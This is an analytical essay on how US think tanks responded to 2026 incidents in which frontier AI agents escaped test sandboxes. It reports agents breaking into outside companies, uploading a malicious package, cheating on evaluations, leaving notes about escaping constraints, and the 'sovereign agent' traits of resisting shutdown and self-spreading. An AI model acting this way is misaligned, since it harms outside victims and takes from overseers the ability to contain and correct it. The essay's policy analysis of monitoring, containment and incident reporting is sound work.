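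Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Configuration errors had left a route to the internet open in the Anthropic and Meta tests, according to The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*.

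### Was it the model or the company?

Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS responded on July 27 with *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). They saw the attack on Hugging Face as a clear case of misalignment because nobody had told the models to do it. They called alignment an open scientific problem that needs new discoveries and that companies cannot solve just by hiring more engineers.

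They also argued that such behavior is common. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had found that models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks. That figure would probably be lower on easier tasks, where a model has less need to cheat. But the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that every frontier model in its July evaluations cheated or tried to.

Leah Siskind, a research fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, blamed people rather than the models. The foundation is a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran, and Siskind used to help run the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security. "AI models are not forces of nature," she wrote in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), an article for The National Interest. She pointed out that someone at OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety limits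 for the test, and that the environment that failed was also designed by people. She accused AI leaders of feigning helplessness about products they had chosen to build, and wanted stronger federal oversight.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) similarly criticized "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides other issues. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) more neutrally described people setting the objective and agents improvising the means, which fits most of the cases.

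OpenAI's escape required both an insecure test environment and a misaligned model that strayed from its task. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute help separate the two failures. CSIS listed the institute among those reporting similar incidents, but, as Scientific American pointed out, the institute's agents never broke out. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, they still went beyond their instructions when they could have finished the task as intended. An insecure environment can't explain that, although some of the institute's prompts were misconfigured.

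The diagnosis matters because a government can require better test environments within a year but can't order a scientific discovery. Most of what Scanlon and Egan recommended would help with the problem Siskind described at least as much as with the one they described.

### Who was watching?

According to Scanlon and Egan, the available evidence suggested that OpenAI learned of the escape about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, also criticized OpenAI for being slow to notice. AEI argued that engineers monitoring the test in real time should have been able to stop the escape, and therefore wanted OpenAI to publish a full timeline. The British institute had no purpose-built system for watching its tests live either.

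There may be other incidents that outsiders don't know about. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, explained in Scanlon and Egan's piece that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents that stay on their own computers. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints. It was unclear whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

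The public record therefore probably overrepresents cases with outside victims. It also comes largely from the developers. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, objected that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and set the terms for examining them.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) returned to the problem in December with *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026). AI companies had moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer, but Verma argued that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept up with what agents can do. A company with strong barriers but poor monitoring may still learn of a failure from the victim.

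The incidents also exposed a gap in IST's February warning scale. The scale separates behavior in tests from incidents in real use, and an agent that attacks a real company during a test doesn't fit well in either category.

### What CNAS asked for in July

Scanlon and Egan had four requests:

1. **Alignment research:** the government should bring AI companies together to keep capabilities from getting far ahead of alignment. Antitrust agencies should confirm that companies may cooperate on it in good faith, and Congress could extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI risks.
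2. **Internal models:** the White House should extend its existing oversight framework to powerful models that companies use only in-house. In early 2026 these were about two months ahead of public ones.
3. **Incident reporting:** companies should have to report serious incidents, including internal ones, and tell the government how they monitor their models.
4. **Money for CAISI:** Congress should give the government's AI testers a budget that matches their job.

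CAISI gets roughly $10 million a year, while the British institute gets about $88 million and priority access to more than $2 billion of national compute. CNAS, the Institute for Progress and the America First Policy Institute had separately proposed budgets of between $59 million and $100 million for CAISI, six to ten times its current budget. The America First Policy Institute is close to President Trump, so this request may have the best chance of support from both parties.

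Scanlon and Egan described alignment as an immature science and feared that competition would keep companies from investing in it, but they didn't ask for public funding for alignment research. A larger CAISI could find more misaligned models without knowing how to fix them. It would also need access to internal models, the second request, because without it even well-funded testers would have missed the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

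### CSIS turns to containment

The AI center at CSIS had left loss of control out of its main announcements before August 24, when it held an event on the subject with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was the keynote speaker, and Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face was there to explain the incident. The program listed nobody from OpenAI, although the moderator, Aalok Mehta, used to work there and one of the panelists, Helen Toner, is a former board member.

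In CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, the podcast version of the panel, the speakers discussed how to make companies comply with a reporting law and how to prevent its abuse. They also discussed who is liable when an AI agent commits a crime, and whether some companies should get a "safe harbor", which would protect them from liability if they meet certain conditions.

The last two subjects conflict. A company that expects a lawsuit over every incident has a reason not to look hard for incidents. Legal protection for companies that report promptly would give them a reason to look, but if it is too generous, they will have less reason to prevent incidents. A workable law might protect companies when they report an incident but still hold them responsible for the harm it caused.

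Mackenzie Arnold, who represented LawAI on the panel, said afterward that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He wanted compulsory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and a government response plan in place before the next major incident.

In *Out of Bounds*, published the same day, Mehta (2026) found deep flaws in frontier labs' cybersecurity and in the rules that govern those labs. A summary from a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP, also titled *Out of Bounds*, lists three remedies: enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during tests, and stronger evaluation requirements.

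CNAS's July article left out containment standards. Such standards let an inspector check a test environment before anything goes wrong, whereas an incident report comes too late to help the first victim. They would need frequent revision, because next year's agents may escape an environment that contains this year's.

### Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations

In September, Brookings published a written roundtable, *Is the AI existential threat real*, in which scholars from several of its programs discussed the dangers and what regulation could do about them. The year before, it had published the argument that more urgent harms should come first. The roundtable's title still treats the threat as an open question, but the introduction asks which regulatory actions are "necessary", which assumes that some are.

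After the escapes, people at the Council on Foreign Relations focused on different subjects. Kat Duffy, a senior fellow for digital policy, spoke on a panel at Johns Hopkins University on September 11 (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). When the moderator asked what she would tell Congress to do right away, she recommended going back to the fundamentals of openness, due process, accountability, and attracting talent. She wanted Americans to know much more about how companies develop AI and who finances it.

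Her example was a data center in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby. A permit process that could have protected them already existed, she said, but officials had cut it short in the rush to support AI. Although the case didn't involve escaped agents, it is a useful warning to anyone drafting a containment law, because officials in a hurry could waive that law too.

Vinh Nguyen, also at the council, addressed the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that carries out the voluntary accord six companies signed with President Trump in September. Nguyen's priorities included self-regulation, the security of open-weight models, and dialogue with China, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Under the government's plan, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization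 to write safety and security standards.

Self-regulation can be quick, and the companies know their systems better than anyone else. American stockbrokers already work under a self-regulatory body that a government agency supervises. But several of the companies that might write the AI standards had just failed to contain their own agents. Siskind would presumably see self-regulation as leaving the problem with the companies that caused it.

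The July and August proposals from CNAS and CSIS mostly concern what happens inside a few large labs. Nguyen fills a gap in them by discussing open-weight models, which anybody can download. No company can switch off an agent that runs on such a model.

Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

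### "Sovereign Agents"

The most alarming response was CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control", which Ben Hayum published with Egan and Caleb Withers on November 3. *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog review by the AI agent Hermes (2026), is one of the fuller public accounts of the report's definitions and recommendations.

Hayum and his co-authors distinguished two kinds of agent that operate outside human control. A persistent agent still has a fixed goal, such as passing a test, and could in principle finish. A sovereign agent pursues its own survival, with no end point. Minimal sovereignty takes two abilities: keeping itself running on some computer, and changing its own goals. Five more make up expanded sovereignty:

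- acquiring resources
- spreading to more computers
- coordinating with other agents
- resisting shutdown
- improving itself.

Their central claim was that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." They based this mostly on the summer's incidents at the four American developers, the British institute's results, and reported escapes at the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, and called these warning shots.

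They recommended that frontier developers name sovereign agents in their safety frameworks and test for them, and that lawmakers require transparency and incident reports. They wanted developers and agencies to build isolated test facilities and ways to shut agents down, and Congress to make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm those agents cause. They also proposed a public-private body modeled on the Conficker Working Group, in which companies and researchers worked together against a computer worm in 2009.

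The Conficker Working Group is a good model for cooperation, but its results were less encouraging. Although it kept the worm's makers from using the computers they had infected, many of those computers stayed infected for years. Conficker also couldn't change its own goals or improve itself.

### Objections to the report

Hermes thought the claimed threat went beyond the evidence. The agents in the summer incidents had narrow tasks and were at most persistent, and their misdeeds, such as stealing credentials, were fairly mundane. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test shows that agents can get past barriers, but not that one would go on to protect its own existence.

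In July, the philosopher Maarten Boudry had objected in *What Does AI Want?* that nearly all scenarios of AI domination assume that AI systems have unified goals or drives like ours. He thinks some models appear to deceive without having any interests for the deception to serve, much as a chatbot can declare its love without feeling any.

This objection doesn't affect persistent agents, which can do damage while following someone else's instructions. It is more relevant to sovereign agents, because survival is part of their definition. But a person could give an agent the goal of surviving, and the report's liability proposal targets people who release such agents. If sovereign agents are most likely to arise this way, they are as much a misuse problem as a misalignment problem, and criminal law matters more than alignment research.

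*On the Loose*, published before the report in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, takes the opposite view. It treats self-sovereign AI as inevitable and rejects the idea that a ban on open-weight models, or any other regulation, could solve the problem. It suggests that people might even want more open-weight models to defend themselves, and that they should fight the agents in some ways and look for a kind of symbiosis with them in others.

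Even if sovereign agents are inevitable, the CNAS recommendations could still help. Governments can't prevent every computer virus, but they still punish people who spread them and organize the cleanup. The same laws could affect how many sovereign agents there are and how much harm they do. But developers' safety frameworks won't be enough, since not everyone who releases an agent will have one.

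Press coverage made the report sound more hopeless than it was. Euronews headlined its article *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026), but the report recommends building kill switches, which would have to work before an agent had spread.

### A survey of the people who give and take the advice

IST and the Future of Life Institute surveyed national-security practitioners on how decision-makers think about AI. IST then invited people from industry, government and research to examine the results. Verma and Karlen (2026) described this in October in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers* and called the survey the first of its kind.

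The survey addresses a claim that IST had previously only asserted. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that people in AI policy often saw loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction. A survey is better evidence of this than the impressions of people who work on the subject. But this one is the first of its kind, so there are no earlier results to show whether the escapes changed anybody's mind. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on catastrophic risk, so the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents are especially important.

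### Did the advice change, or only the tone?

At CNAS and CSIS, the advice changed.

| Who | Before the escapes | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and co-authors, CNAS | Compulsory testing and information sharing only if voluntary arrangements fail (November 2025) | Compulsory incident reporting, including for internal models (July 2026) |
| Hayum, Egan and Withers, CNAS | Voluntary guidelines on records, and research on "cyberautonomy" (March 2026) | Compulsory transparency and reporting, and liability for harm (November 2026) |
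| AI center, CSIS | Loss of control absent from its main announcements | Enforceable containment standards (August 2026) |
| Council on Foreign Relations | A coalition of companies with common tests (Goldstein, 2026) | Self-regulation among the priorities for a White House task force (Nguyen, October 2026) |

Egan is the best person to follow because she helped write all four CNAS texts, two from before the escapes and two from after. One company apparently learned from the victim that its own agent had escaped. That is fairly good evidence that voluntary arrangements had failed, so she may have applied her old view to new facts.

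Hayum's change is harder to interpret. In their March reply to CAISI, he and his co-authors worried that excessive caution would stall the use of agents, or that use would spread unchecked until a serious breach forced a disruptive correction. The second is close to what happened. But part of the difference comes from the audience. CAISI writes voluntary guidance, so there was little point in asking it for a liability law, while *Sovereign Agents* was also written for Congress. The danger was not new to them, since their description of cyberautonomy already included most of the seven abilities.

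Compulsory reporting was also under discussion in Washington before OpenAI's disclosure. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on June 25, almost four weeks earlier. The escapes probably sped up a move toward legislation that had already begun. By September, members of Congress were drafting bills quickly, and experts had a better reason to propose laws than in the spring.

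On the four tests used earlier, CNAS and CSIS now do better on binding measures but not on accepting a disadvantage in national competition. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. Neither CNAS's July article nor the main recommendations of *Sovereign Agents* would make a developer wait before training a stronger model. Scanlon and Egan come closest by proposing that companies meet to keep capabilities from getting far ahead of alignment, but they don't specify what happens if capabilities are already far ahead.

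Think tanks also still frame AI as a race. In a more recent commentary for CNAS, *China's AI Diplomacy Is Working*, Daniel Remler argued that Washington must treat its AI dialogue with Beijing as part of the competition if it wants to keep its lead and make real progress on safety. This may be good negotiating advice, but it assumes that keeping the lead is compatible with making progress on safety. An agent escaping from the leading country's own lab is a reason to doubt that.
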